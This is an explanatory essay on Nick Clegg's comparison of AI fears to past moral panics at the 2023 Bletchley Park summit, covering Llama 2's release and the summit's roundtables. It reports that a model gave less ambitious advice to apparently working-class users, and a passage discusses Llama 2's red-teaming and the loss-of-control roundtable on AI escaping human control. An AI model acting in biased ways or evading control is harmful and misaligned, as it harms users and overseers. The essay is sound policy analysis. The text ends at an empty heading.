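# Nick Clegg at the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit

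## Clegg, Meta and the purpose of the summit

The AI Safety Summit was an international conference on the dangers of artificial intelligence. The UK government held it on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the country house in Milton Keynes where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. It was the first global summit on the subject, and 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of AI. Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister of the UK, represented Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram. He compared public alarm about AI to earlier moral panics and wanted governments to deal with existing problems first.

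Clegg led the Liberal Democrats from 2007 to 2015 and was deputy prime minister from 2010 to 2015, in a coalition with David Cameron's Conservatives. He lost his seat in Parliament in 2017. Facebook, now Meta, hired him in October 2018 as head of global affairs and communications. *Who Is Nick Clegg, Facebook's New Head of Global Affairs?* (Bach, 2018) cites a Guardian report that the company's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, had courted him for months and persuaded him by promising a leading part in company strategy.

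Facebook's worst troubles at the time were political. It was recovering from the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had exploited its users' data, and governments were debating how to regulate social media. Bloomberg News' *Facebook hires ex-U.K. deputy PM Nick Clegg as global affairs head* (2018) described the job as global lobbying and noted that Clegg had sat in the European Parliament and knew the EU's institutions well. In February 2022 Zuckerberg promoted him to president of global affairs. Zuckerberg's announcement, quoted in Culliford and Balu's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg promotes Nick Clegg to lead on policy issues*, said Clegg would lead on all policy matters, deal with governments as they considered new regulations, and make the public case for Meta's products. Speaking about AI in 2023 was therefore part of his job, which is a good reason to check his claims but doesn't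 make them wrong.

### Llama 2 and the July interview

By the summer of 2023 Meta had a large stake in how governments thought about AI because of its large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. Training produces billions of numbers, called parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model. OpenAI and Google kept the parameters of their leading models private and offered access through their own services, while Meta published the parameters of its models. A model whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify is an open model; in 2023 Meta and the press called this "open source".

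Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, in versions of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, free for research and commercial use. Users had to accept a licence and a policy that banned certain uses. In its announcement, Meta (2023) argued that openness made AI safer because thousands of outside developers could test a model and find its faults quickly. Open release also made business sense because it brought in a large amount of free testing, as a BBC report on MyJoyOnline pointed out. The report added that the first Llama had leaked online within a week of its launch, so in some ways Meta no longer had a choice. OpenAI had moved in the opposite direction, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, called its earlier policy of open release "wrong" and "not wise". Rules against publishing powerful models would therefore have affected OpenAI and Google little, but would have undermined a central part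 of Meta's strategy.

Clegg defended the release on BBC radio the next morning. He said that the hype had run ahead of the technology, and that many warnings of existential threats concerned "models that don't currently exist", systems able to think for themselves and reproduce. He said the models Meta was releasing fell far short of that and were in many ways "quite stupid". He described them as giant auto-fill tools that guessed the next word in response to a prompt and had no autonomous intelligence (Taylor, 2023, *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually*).

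This was roughly right as a description of the mechanism. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), a technical paper by Meta's own researchers, described a model trained on 2 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words) and then tuned with human ratings of its answers. But we learn little about what a system can do from knowing that it guesses the next word. The paper reported as a surprise that the chat version could work out how to use a series of software tools without being given labelled examples of tool use.

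"Quite stupid" is more defensible as a comparison. Llama 2 scored 56.8% on a standard set of school mathematics problems, compared with 92.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4, and 29.9% on a programming test, compared with 67.0%. The figures support Clegg's description of the models Meta was giving away, but not the wider impression that AI in general was at that level in July 2023, when GPT-4 was already in use.

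Clegg also defended the release by pointing to Meta's testing. Dame Wendy Hall, who co-chaired a government review of AI, had likened the release to handing people a template for a nuclear bomb. Clegg called this "complete hyperbole" and replied, according to LBC's *Talk of AI dangers has ‘run ahead of the technology’* (2023), that 350 people had stress-tested Meta's models over several months. Touvron and colleagues also report that over 350 people took part in "red teams", groups who attack a model to find its weaknesses. They included employees, contractors and outside vendors, some of them specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and misinformation. Over several rounds of this work, the number of prompts that drew a forbidden answer from the smallest model fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per tester per hour. The teams also checked whether the models could help with nuclear, biological, chemical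 or cyber weapons, and called what they found marginal.

Clegg said he could assert "without any fear of contradiction" that Meta's models were safer than any other open ones. Touvron and colleagues were more cautious in their paper. They wrote that their tests had covered only English output and could not cover every scenario, and they held back a fourth version, of 34 billion parameters, because they lacked time to red-team it. They found that Llama 2's chat versions broke safety rules about as often as rival models or less often when given some 2,000 hostile prompts, but they warned that their content standards probably favoured their own model. These safety results were for the tuned chat versions. Meta also published the untuned models, and its researchers told users of those to take particular care.

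In a Financial Times op-ed, summarised in National Technology News' *Openness around AI is ‘the way forward’*, Clegg acknowledged that more advanced AI "may necessitate a different response" if it became plausible. He argued for openness on the basis that there was time for both the technology and its guardrails to develop.

### Why Sunak called the summit

Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, agreed with President Biden in June 2023 that the UK would host a summit on AI risk. He wanted the country to become the "geographical home" of AI safety regulation. He explained his reasons most fully in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October, which Computer Weekly reported in *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*. He said that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, that criminals could use it for fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks, and that in the most unlikely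 and extreme cases humanity could lose control of it completely. Sunak told people not to lose sleep over a loss of control and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen, but he considered the consequences too serious to ignore.

Sunak also objected that the only people testing the safety of AI were the companies building it. He announced a government AI Safety Institute to examine new models, and proposed an international panel of experts like the one that reports on climate change. He did not propose a quick law, because he argued that governments could hardly write sensible rules for something they did not yet fully understand.

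The summit's subject was "frontier AI", which the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. At the time, that mainly meant the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. The law firm Bristows traced much of the summit's focus to a paper published that July by researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and several policy organisations. The paper used the term more narrowly, for models that might be dangerous enough to threaten public safety, while the government's definition depended only on capability. Read strictly, the government's definition would have excluded Llama 2, which was well behind GPT-4, but nobody expected open models to stay behind permanently, and officials put them on the agenda.

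Within frontier AI, the government chose to focus on the risks of misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control, where an advanced system stops following human intentions. It left misinformation, bias and mass automation mainly to domestic policy and to international bodies already working on them, including the OECD and the Council of Europe, but said it did not mean to minimise these issues.

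### The guests and the programme

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 27 governments besides the UK as confirmed attendees, along with 40 companies and industry bodies, 46 universities and civil society groups and seven multilateral organisations. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) reported that half of the 40 had their headquarters in the US. Sunak invited China after a fierce argument in Britain about whether he should, and Beijing sent a vice-minister of science and technology. Meta sent Clegg and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun.

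Biden sent his vice-president, Kamala Harris, and the leaders of France, Germany and Canada did not attend either. War in the Middle East was taking up much of world leaders' attention that autumn. Trade unions were also absent, and Andrew Pakes of the Prospect union complained that the organisers had shut out unions and workers even though employers were already using AI widely. The organisers wanted a small, focused discussion and capped the meeting at about 100 people, partly because of the size of the house.

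The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) programme divided the first day into eight roundtables. Four dealt with risks: misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the effects of AI on society, including election disruption, bias, crime and global inequality. The other four asked what AI developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. The descriptions of the sessions on leaps in capability and national policy mentioned open models, so Meta's release strategy was formally up for discussion. So was Clegg's favourite example, election disinformation, though it shared a session with several other subjects. On the second day Sunak met a smaller group of governments, companies and experts while Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, worked on next steps with her foreign counterparts.

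### Which danger should come first

Existential risk here means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Near-term harms are those that AI already causes or could cause within a year or two, such as disinformation, bias and fraud. Some risks fit neither category. For example, a terrorist who used a chatbot to help plan a biological attack might kill thousands of people without threatening the species, and could do so well before any machine escaped control. Much of the summit's agenda concerned risks of this kind, which the public argument tended to overlook.

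Most people at Bletchley thought both dangers deserved some attention, but they disagreed about how likely each was and where to put limited money and effort. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, set out the positions in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. Before the summit, the computer scientist Stuart Russell had argued that people are deliberately trying to build something cleverer than themselves and look likely to succeed, and that the consequences could extend to extinction. If that is right, waiting for proof is a poor policy, because the proof might arrive with the disaster. Sunak made a milder version of this argument.

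Martin leaned the other way, drawing on his own field. Governments had worried in good faith about a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, and meanwhile neglected the ordinary software flaws behind mass data theft and daily disruption. He feared that talk of extinction would divert effort in the same way. Yet he also defended the summit by pointing to the internet, whose designers had not planned for abuse, leaving everyone else to deal with the consequences later. The two lessons are compatible, though the first warns against focusing on a remote catastrophe and the second against putting off safety work until the harm is plain.

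Clegg sided with those who prioritised AI's current problems over its future risks. At Concordia's event *A Conversation with Sir Nick Clegg, President of Global Affairs of Meta*, he said that people who spend all their time anticipating tomorrow "won't fix the issues that we know are present today". Gina Neff, who ran a technology and democracy centre at Cambridge, also raised a near-term concern, though one that Meta was unlikely to press. She objected before the summit that its agenda left out the power of a few large firms over the economy. Some critics suspected commercial motives among those more concerned with future risks too, believing that the leading AI companies welcomed regulation because it would keep smaller competitors out.

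### What outsiders can know

The roundtables were private. The organisers confined journalists to a media centre in a separate building, with a few short interviews and some off-the-record briefings, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit*, whose reporter was among them. One prominent journalist compared the arrangements to an event run by the Chinese state, because reporters who left the media room without permission and a government chaperone could be challenged by security or the police.

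The UK government published the chairs' summaries of the roundtables in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The summaries name each chair and list a few points from the discussion, but they attribute none of these points to a participant. A reader cannot tell whether a point reflects general agreement or one persuasive speaker, or which points Clegg or LeCun would have disputed. Participants' accounts add a little. Martin counted both men among the optimists and wrote that Meta had turned up in force, but quoted nothing that either man said in the room. The evidence for Clegg's argument in his own words comes from his public statements.

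## What Clegg said, and whether the comparison holds

At an event in London just before the summit, probably on Tuesday 31 October 2023, Clegg compared the alarm about AI to earlier moral panics. The Times and the Guardian covered his remarks, and other outlets repeated them the next day without naming the host. The event was most likely the AI Fringe, a week of public talks centred on the British Library. *Data Policy Digest* (2023), a newsletter from the data policy campaign group Connected by Data, lists a fireside chat with Clegg there on the Tuesday, on "why we need this conversation", and no other event with him that week. *AI Fringe* (Smith, 2023) describes the programme as completely independent of the summit and open to communities that had historically had little part in the discussion.

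### From the London event to the summit

At the London event, Clegg talked mostly about hype. He said new technologies always produce it, with "excessive zeal amongst the advocates and excessive pessimism amongst the critics". He remembered a moral panic about video games in the 1980s and said that radio, the bicycle and the internet had each set off one too. He also doubted the forecasts of people inside the industry, saying that what happens next often doesn't turn out "as those who are most steeped in it believe". PC Gamer took this last remark from the Guardian's report.

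In *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*, Hogg (2023) relays two more points from the Times. Clegg said people had predicted ten years earlier that automation would eliminate truck drivers by 2023, but that the US instead had a shortage of them. He also complained of a "Dutch auction" around the risks, in which critics tried to outdo each other with increasingly outlandish scenarios.

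On the morning of 1 November, as delegates gathered at Bletchley Park, Clegg spoke on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme. He called the summit a "worthwhile endeavour" but didn't want "proximate challenges" to be "crowded out by a lot of speculative, sometimes somewhat futuristic predictions", according to Forrest's *AI could be used to interfere with 2024 elections, Nick Clegg warns* (2023). He wanted industry and governments to start working together "right now" on the part that generative AI (software that produces realistic text, images, audio and video) would play in the coming year's elections in Britain and the United States. He also thought it made more sense to regulate the "use cases" of AI than to micromanage the technology through legislation. A Guernsey Press report with the same title (2023) has almost identical quotations, so the two probably share an agency source.

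Oliver Dowden, who then held Clegg's old job of deputy prime minister, told the BBC that Clegg was "absolutely right" about elections. He said the summit would discuss them that day, and he put bias, disinformation and deepfakes (fabricated recordings or images of real people) first among the risks it would cover.

It is less clear what Clegg said during the summit itself. In its running summary of the first day, DailyAI (2023) reported that he called for consistent rules across the major jurisdictions and warned of the "danger" of speculating too much about AI's future, but it didn't say where he made either remark. The summary runs from the latest event to the earliest, and Clegg's remarks are at the bottom, below the technology secretary's comments, so they may well be further extracts from his morning interviews.

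### What he left open

Clegg acknowledged that AI posed near-term harms, and he wanted governments to take up disinformation first. PC Gamer's article nevertheless presented him as telling the public there was nothing to worry about. It objected that video games had never threatened thousands of jobs or faked inflammatory remarks by a public figure, and it cited people whom police had wrongly arrested because of faulty facial recognition. These are fair objections to the comparison if it covers everything people fear about AI, but most of the examples are near-term harms of the kind Clegg acknowledged.

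The quotations also don't show him permanently ruling out existential risk. In July he had said that many of the warnings concerned "models that don't currently exist", as Taylor reported, and he had acknowledged in the Financial Times that more advanced systems might need a different response. His position in November was about which risks to address first and how much attention to give them. He thought the talk of catastrophe went beyond the evidence and was taking up attention that governments needed for something else.

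The comparison with bicycles suggests more than that, though. People today think the critics of the bicycle were wrong, not just early. A listener who heard only Clegg's most widely repeated line would reasonably conclude that the fear of AI would eventually look just as silly.

### The argument from past scares

Clegg never set out his argument formally. In order, it runs roughly like this:

1. New technologies regularly provoke alarm out of proportion to the danger.
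2. Video games, radio, the bicycle and the internet all did so.
3. The alarm about AI is of the same kind.
4. The alarm about AI is therefore probably out of proportion too, and governments should put present problems first.

Earlier technologies did cause similar alarm. In the 1890s some doctors warned that cycling would leave riders, especially women, with a permanently strained "bicycle face". In 1981 the Labour MP George Foulkes asked the House of Commons for a bill to control Space Invaders and other electronic games, and lost by 114 votes to 94, though PC Gamer's writer didn't recall governments clamouring to regulate video games in the 1980s. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), by the Cambridge psychologist Amy Orben, opens with a 1941 study in which an American paediatrician concluded that more than half of the children she had examined were severely addicted to crime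 dramas on the radio and in the cinema.

Orben also explains why such episodes recur. A new technology spreads among the young, adults become worried, and politicians under pressure to respond turn to scientists. The scientists have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they start again from nothing, and by the time they have decent evidence the public has moved on to the next device. If this is right, public alarm is weak evidence of how dangerous a technology is, because the same process would produce alarm whether or not the technology was harmful.

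Orben's work supports Clegg less than it seems to. If alarm is a poor guide to how dangerous a technology is, alarm about AI is not good evidence that AI is safe. Orben argues that the cycle of panics slows research and makes policy too late to steer a technology while it is still new, which is not an argument for waiting. Her examples also concern the effects of entertainment and communication on young minds, so they have little bearing on whether a machine could help someone make a weapon or escape its operators' control.

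The internet doesn't fit well in Clegg's list because, although some early fears about it were absurd, fraud, the trade in images of child abuse and foreign interference in elections all happened much as people had warned. At the Concordia event, his interviewer, Caroline Hyde of Bloomberg, said that regulation "wasn't there in time for the era of social media, safety, and misinformation". Facebook had hired Clegg partly because of the problems that followed.

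A bigger weakness is that he picked only scares that came to little or nothing. One could also list warnings that proved right. In 1898, Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers. Britain completed its ban in 1999, and past exposure still kills about 5,000 people there a year. Leaded petrol and the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer also had early critics. Either list would show that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

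For a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had cited as false alarms about health or the environment. They judged that only four were clear cases of governments regulating a danger that didn't exist: the American swine flu scare of 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. In most of the others, the risk was real or the science was still unsettled.

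This is useful evidence against the belief that regulators are always reacting to false alarms, but it doesn't mean that 84 of every 88 warnings come true. Hansen and Tickner started with documented disputes, so they left out the many warnings that were forgotten. They also didn't count unsettled cases as false alarms, which kept the number low. One of the four false alarms also shows that precaution can cause harm. The US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and stopped after some of them developed a paralysing nerve disorder.

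### Bicycles, asbestos or neither

The comparison therefore depends largely on which past cases AI resembles, and Clegg gave no reason for choosing his. The near-term harms look more like asbestos than bicycles in one important respect, because they already had victims in 2023. A person whom police arrested because of a bad facial recognition match is evidence of harm, as a sick factory worker was. The mechanism is known, although the scale may be far smaller.

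The fear of existential risk from AI fits neither group well. Unlike the fear of video games, it came partly from leading researchers in the field, who gave technical reasons for it. But it was not based on injuries, as the case against asbestos was, and the systems people feared most had not yet been built. Clegg would have done better to argue about AI itself than about bicycles. For example, the Blavatnik School of Government notes that Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute points to energy and water supplies as limits on runaway AI. Those limits are at least a reason to expect the danger to stop short of the worst forecasts.

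Genetic engineering offers a closer precedent. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they might create dangerous microbes. Scientists met at Asilomar in California the following year and agreed on containment rules, which governments relaxed as experience accumulated. The feared outbreaks did not happen, so Clegg could fairly count this as another case of experts being too pessimistic. But the biologists could not have known in 1974 how things would turn out, the pause was short, and the field went on to flourish. It is also hard to tell whether the precautions prevented outbreaks or the danger never existed.

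The size of the possible loss matters as well as how often warnings prove false. Suppose that 19 out of 20 warnings of some kind are false, that heeding each one causes a loss of 1 unit, and that ignoring a true one causes a loss of 100. Heeding all twenty loses 20 units and prevents a loss of 100, so acting is worthwhile even though nearly every alarm is false. Past false alarms alone therefore do not justify ignoring the next warning. Clegg would also need to show that the precautions were burdensome or the potential damage modest.

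The best defence of Clegg is that this arithmetic breaks down in the case where he most objected to it. If the loss is the whole human future, almost any probability above zero will justify almost any precaution, and whoever describes the worst disaster wins the argument. His jibe about an auction makes more sense given this problem. The arithmetic also assumes that the precautions work. In 2023 nobody had a tested way to control a kind of system that did not exist, whereas officials knew which elections they had to protect and in which months they would take place. It is reasonable to give a large share of the effort to a problem with a known date and some known remedies, but that doesn't mean the other problem should get very little, particularly if the research it needs takes years.

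### The truck drivers

Clegg's one reported example of a failed forecast partly holds up. Confidence about self-driving vehicles was common around 2013. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said in September 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years, but five years later they still could not.

A forecast that truck drivers would be gone by 2023 is harder to trace to anyone prominent. The most influential study of the time, *The Future of Employment* (2013) by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, gave heavy-truck driving a 79% chance of being technically possible to automate, "perhaps" within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne did not try to predict how many jobs would actually be lost. Clegg was answering a cruder version of their estimate that circulated in the press.

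Clegg was right that the drivers were still there. The US had about 1.6 million drivers of heavy trucks in 2013 and about 2 million in 2023. It is less clear whether the country was short of them. The American Trucking Associations, the industry's main lobby, estimated a shortage of about 78,000 drivers in 2022. *Is the U.S. Labor Market for Truck Drivers Broken?* (2019), by Stephen Burks and Kristen Monaco, found that the market worked much like those for other manual jobs, where higher pay brings in more workers. The big long-distance carriers complained of shortages largely because so many of their drivers left. By the time Clegg spoke, freight was also in a slump, and the trucking company Yellow had collapsed that August, eliminating some 30,000 jobs.

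Driverless trucks arrived late and in small numbers. Aurora, an American company, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in the spring of 2025. Within weeks it put a human observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request. At the start of 2026 it was aiming for more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year, a tiny number compared with two million drivers. The technology that enthusiasts described in 2013 was feasible, but they were badly wrong about the pace.

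Apart from the point about moral panics, the example is a good warning against taking AI companies' timetables at face value. People expected truck driving jobs to disappear because they believed engineers who promised too much, so the mistake began as excessive zeal and only then became a reason for gloom. But the example isn't evidence about whether a technology would be safe once it worked.

### Warnings from the builders

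In 2023 some of the people building AI warned that it might do something like end civilisation, which the makers of video games did not say about their products. Hogg notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed a short warning in May along with hundreds of experts, and that Elon Musk was among 1,100 people who had called in March for a moratorium on developing advanced systems. Manufacturers of dangerous products have more often played down the risks, as asbestos firms did for decades with what their own doctors told them.

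A company that admits a danger against its own interest should be taken seriously, but it isn't obvious that the AI companies were acting against theirs. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain and had taught Altman at Stanford, told the Australian Financial Review that many large companies "would find it convenient" not to compete with open models. Heavy regulation could spare them that competition. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, answered that his leaving Google to speak freely about the existential threat did not fit the idea of a conspiracy by big companies.

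Both men may be right. In the words Hogg quotes, Ng said that the fear was useful to some companies, not that they had invented it. Hinton's departure is good evidence that he was sincere, but it isn't evidence about Altman's motives. A sincere forecast can also be wrong. Musk's motives are even less clear, because he founded an AI company in the same year that he called for the moratorium.

Meta's motives are open to suspicion too, because rules on open models would have cost it money. If a financial interest disqualified people from the debate, it would have disqualified both Clegg and Altman. Such interests are a reason to check what each side says. Clegg's best point about insiders, that people close to a technology often misjudge it even when they are sincere, doesn't depend on their interests.

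Experts do misjudge the timing of AI progress, but in both directions. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, guessed that a computer might need another ten years to beat the best human players. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players, in March 2016. A dangerous system could therefore arrive earlier or later than experts fear. Clegg's assurance that such systems were far off was also a forecast from inside the industry, so it is open to the same doubt.

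### Rules for uses

There is a sound argument for the use-case regulation Clegg favoured, which sets rules on what AI is used for rather than on building or releasing models. The same model can help a pupil write an essay or a fraudster write an email. Fraud law applies whatever software the fraudster uses, and existing lending rules can hold a bank responsible when it relies on a model to refuse loans. Lawmakers who try to regulate the model have to guess everything people might do with it, and their guesses will soon be out of date.

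This works best where someone identifiable does the harm and punishing them afterwards is an adequate response. It works less well for a biological attack, where punishment comes too late, and for an open model, which the developer can't recall once people have downloaded it. It hardly works at all for loss of control, because the danger would come from the system's own behaviour even if its owner had a lawful purpose. Clegg's advice on regulation therefore depends on his judgement about which dangers to take seriously now. Anyone who thinks the extreme risks are close will want some checks on models before their release. Those checks would also have burdened Meta more than rules on uses, which fall mainly on whoever deploys a model.

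Even election disinformation, Clegg's own example, is hard to address with rules of this kind. A law can forbid a fake recording of a candidate, but its maker may be anonymous or abroad, and the vote may be over before the police find out. The platforms where it spreads, including Facebook and Instagram, often have the best chance of stopping it.

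## What the summit's documents and participants show

A UK government photograph shows Clegg speaking at a roundtable that Oliver Dowden hosted on the second day of the summit. This was almost certainly the session on priorities for international attention on AI over the five years to 2028, because it is the only one Dowden chaired among the sessions that the government wrote up from that day.

The published note has five points, which cover the benefits of AI for public services, medicine and the response to climate emergencies, the need for public trust, investment in skills, and a role for academics and civil society. It mentions risks mainly as something to deal with so that people can enjoy the benefits, and it does not mention elections, extinction or open models. Almost anyone at Bletchley, including Clegg, could have agreed with every point. The photograph is good evidence that he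 spoke, and the note is good evidence of what the group discussed, but neither records what he said.

Sunak held a separate session that day on nearly the same theme. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI safety summit* (2023) listed only governments and international bodies as due to attend. Sunak's session with the AI companies came afterwards.

### Replies to Clegg

Dowden gave the most direct reply on record on the first morning of the summit, when he told the BBC that Clegg was "absolutely right" to raise elections. Hardly anyone disputed that part of Clegg's case. In Forrest's report, Dowden doesn't comment on moral panics or on whether speculation was crowding out other problems.

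Ciaran Martin came closer to endorsing Clegg's broader argument. In his piece for the Blavatnik School of Government, he described optimists such as Clegg and LeCun as very positive about the technology and fairly relaxed about its dangers, and placed himself nearer to them than to the people who feared extinction. His example of hype diverting effort was the feared "Cyber 9/11", which proved a false alarm. It is a better precedent than the bicycle, because it is hard to name a serious problem that anyone neglected because of bicycle face. Still, this is one expert's reading of one field, and he gave no figures for how governments had divided their effort.

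Martin thought that even "the wildest optimist" would accept some monitoring of existential risk. He attended on the first day, so he didn't hear what Clegg said at Dowden's roundtable on the second.

The harshest response came from outside the summit, from The Citizens, a non-profit journalism organisation that led a rival People's AI Summit. Its executive director, Clara Maguire, issued a statement on the first day, *PM Sunak Debases Himself, His Country with Desperate Musk Chat*. She said that when Clegg comes to town representing Meta and promising online safety, "you know the fox is guarding the hen house". Yet Maguire wanted much the same priorities as Clegg. She called for a focus on the immediate harms of AI and complained that today's risks were not on Sunak's agenda. That was an exaggeration, since one of the four roundtables on risks dealt with them. They disagreed over whether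 a company that owned large social networks could be trusted to set those priorities.

Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review* describes an open letter in which more than 100 trade unions and civil society organisations made a similar argument. They called the summit a "missed opportunity" because it favoured speculative future risks over existing harms and because big technology firms dominated it. Clegg could have cited the first complaint to support his view, but the second applied to his employer.

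No participant seems to have publicly responded to the moral panic comparison itself. The Guardian's story about Clegg's remarks also included warnings from Stuart Russell and Connor Leahy, the head of the AI safety company Conjecture, but neither was replying to him.

### How far the participants disagreed

Like Clegg, Aidan Gomez, the head of the language-model company Cohere, wanted more attention for present problems. He hoped that "Terminator" scenarios would not dominate the summit and promised to push for a focus on "practical, near-term harms", according to Bloomberg's *AI doomers take center stage at the UK's AI Summit*.

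LeCun's argument was more hostile than Clegg's. He accused rivals, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, of playing up existential risk to achieve regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the established companies. Hassabis called the criticism preposterous. Bloomberg reported the accusation and the denial without evidence for either, so the exchange is little help in judging anyone's motives. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, also complained of industry capture, but she meant the whole industry's hold on the discussion. She warned in TIME's *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023) that letting companies set the tone would produce regulation that entrenched their interests.

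Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who then ran Inflection AI, agreed with Clegg about existing models but drew a different conclusion. He told reporters that he saw no evidence of significant catastrophic harm from models of GPT-4's size. But he expected models up to 1,000 times larger within three or four years, and said the industry would have to consider a pause very seriously at some point within the next five years or so.

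Two people argued that concerns about immediate harms and long-term risks need not compete. Matt Clifford, who helped organise the summit as Sunak's representative, told reporters that its focus was "next year's models", not the long term. A week later he told MPs that twelve months was a long time in AI and that he rejected the division between short-term and long-term risks (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who had called for a pause in developing powerful systems, said that people worried about loss of control had realised they needed those who warned about immediate harms as political allies to get any safety standards at all.

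Neither argument makes money and expert staff less scarce. But Clifford gave the MPs one practical example of shared work. The government's new AI Safety Institute opened each roundtable with a presentation, and one showed a model giving less ambitious advice when the user seemed to be working class. The people testing models for dangerous capabilities could evidently test them for bias too. As an organiser, Clifford had good reason to present the summit as balanced, but he was making a specific claim about what participants saw, and the official sitting next to him said much the same about the institute's early work.

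### What the chairs recorded

The chairs' summaries support the first half of Clegg's case better than the second. At the roundtable on loss of control, which the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo chaired, the recorded view was that current models posed no existential risk. The UK government's note gives three reasons why the systems of 2023 were relatively easy to control:

1. They needed a human to prompt them.
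2. They generally failed when someone asked them to plan over time towards a goal.
3. They had limited ability to take actions in the real world.

These are much better grounds for calm than the history of the bicycle, because they concern AI itself and researchers can check them again for each new model. But the group thought future models were likely to improve on all three. They were unsure whether anyone could ever build a system that largely escaped human control, and they had too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI.

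Clegg had said nothing in public that conflicted with this, but he would probably have objected to the group's next suggestion, that it might be right to act in the near term, with tighter restrictions on some frontier development or "potentially even a pause", while work on safety continued. The group added that such measures would depend on governments being able to stop bad actors from getting round them. The suggestion was tentative, but it came from a group that had just found no existential risk in existing models.

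Participants in the roundtable on misuse said that GPT-4 and its equivalents already made it slightly easier for unsophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons, and they expected this effect to grow. So the danger fits neither side of Clegg's contrast between "proximate challenges" and futuristic predictions.

The fourth roundtable, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, covered AI's effects on society, including elections. Apart from its title and description, the roundtable's note contains nothing specific about elections. It describes the risks of known frontier AI as an "existential threat to democracy", human rights and equality, using "existential" in a different sense from the debate about extinction. It calls for better use of existing tools and for clarity about how existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property apply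 to AI, which is close to the use-case regulation Clegg favoured.

In a session that Michelle Donelan chaired on the second day, some ministers were worried about deepfakes and disinformation in the coming elections. According to the UK government's notes, these risks were already materialising and only a coordinated effort between governments and industry would work. Clegg had asked for almost exactly this on the radio the previous morning. The similarity doesn't show that he persuaded anyone, because Clifford told the MPs that Donelan's ministerial sessions were for countries only, and Dowden had planned to raise elections anyway.

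The UK published all these points as chair of the summit, not as government policy. It did not attribute them to anyone, so the mention of a pause shows that the subject came up, but not that participants agreed on it.

### The Bletchley Declaration

The declaration, by contrast, has named signatories and an agreed wording. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) first lists everyday concerns such as bias, privacy and deceptive content, and calls them "critically important". It then warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether intentional or not, with particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the amplification of risks such as disinformation. It does not mention extinction, elections or open models.

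*Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety*, published by the University of Oxford, includes opposing views from two Oxford professors on how broadly the summit defined safety. John Tasioulas, a philosopher, thought the signatories had stretched "safety" to include almost every value, and hoped this meant they had dropped an overly narrow focus on existential risk. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute thought the summit had defined safety so narrowly that it ignored a decade of research on the harms of existing systems. The declaration's wording better supports Tasioulas, because it gives near-term harms plenty of room. Kak also noticed that the scope seemed to have widened late in the preparations, and welcomed the change.

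Mittelstadt has a point about the follow-up work. The countries' plan for further cooperation is mostly about frontier AI: shared evidence on its risks, tools for safety testing and a network of safety researchers. They left everyday harms largely to existing bodies. Clegg's fear that near-term problems would be crowded out was therefore wrong about the declaration's text but had some basis in this plan. The declaration was a public statement and created no formal obligations, as Clifford told the MPs.

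### The dispute over open models

Clifford told the same MPs that open models had come up in both the roundtables and the negotiations over the declaration, and that they would be one of the hardest issues for policymakers internationally. The roundtable on unpredictable advances, chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, noted that open models help with transparency and research, but that nobody can withdraw one with dangerous capabilities after its release.

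Clegg advised dealing with present problems first. Waiting for better evidence is sensible if people can change course when it arrives. The case for waiting is weakest for the kind of release that Meta favoured, because that is hardest to reverse.

However, the warning applied only to models with dangerous capabilities, and Meta's tests had found little sign of these in Llama 2. Participants in the scientists' roundtable noted that a model's size matters in this debate, and asked people to discuss it "not too heatedly". Jess Whittlestone, who attended for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, told TIME there was quite a bit of agreement on the need for options beyond fully open and fully closed models. But people differed on what those options should be, and the summit had too many other subjects to cover to settle the matter.

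### The testing agreement

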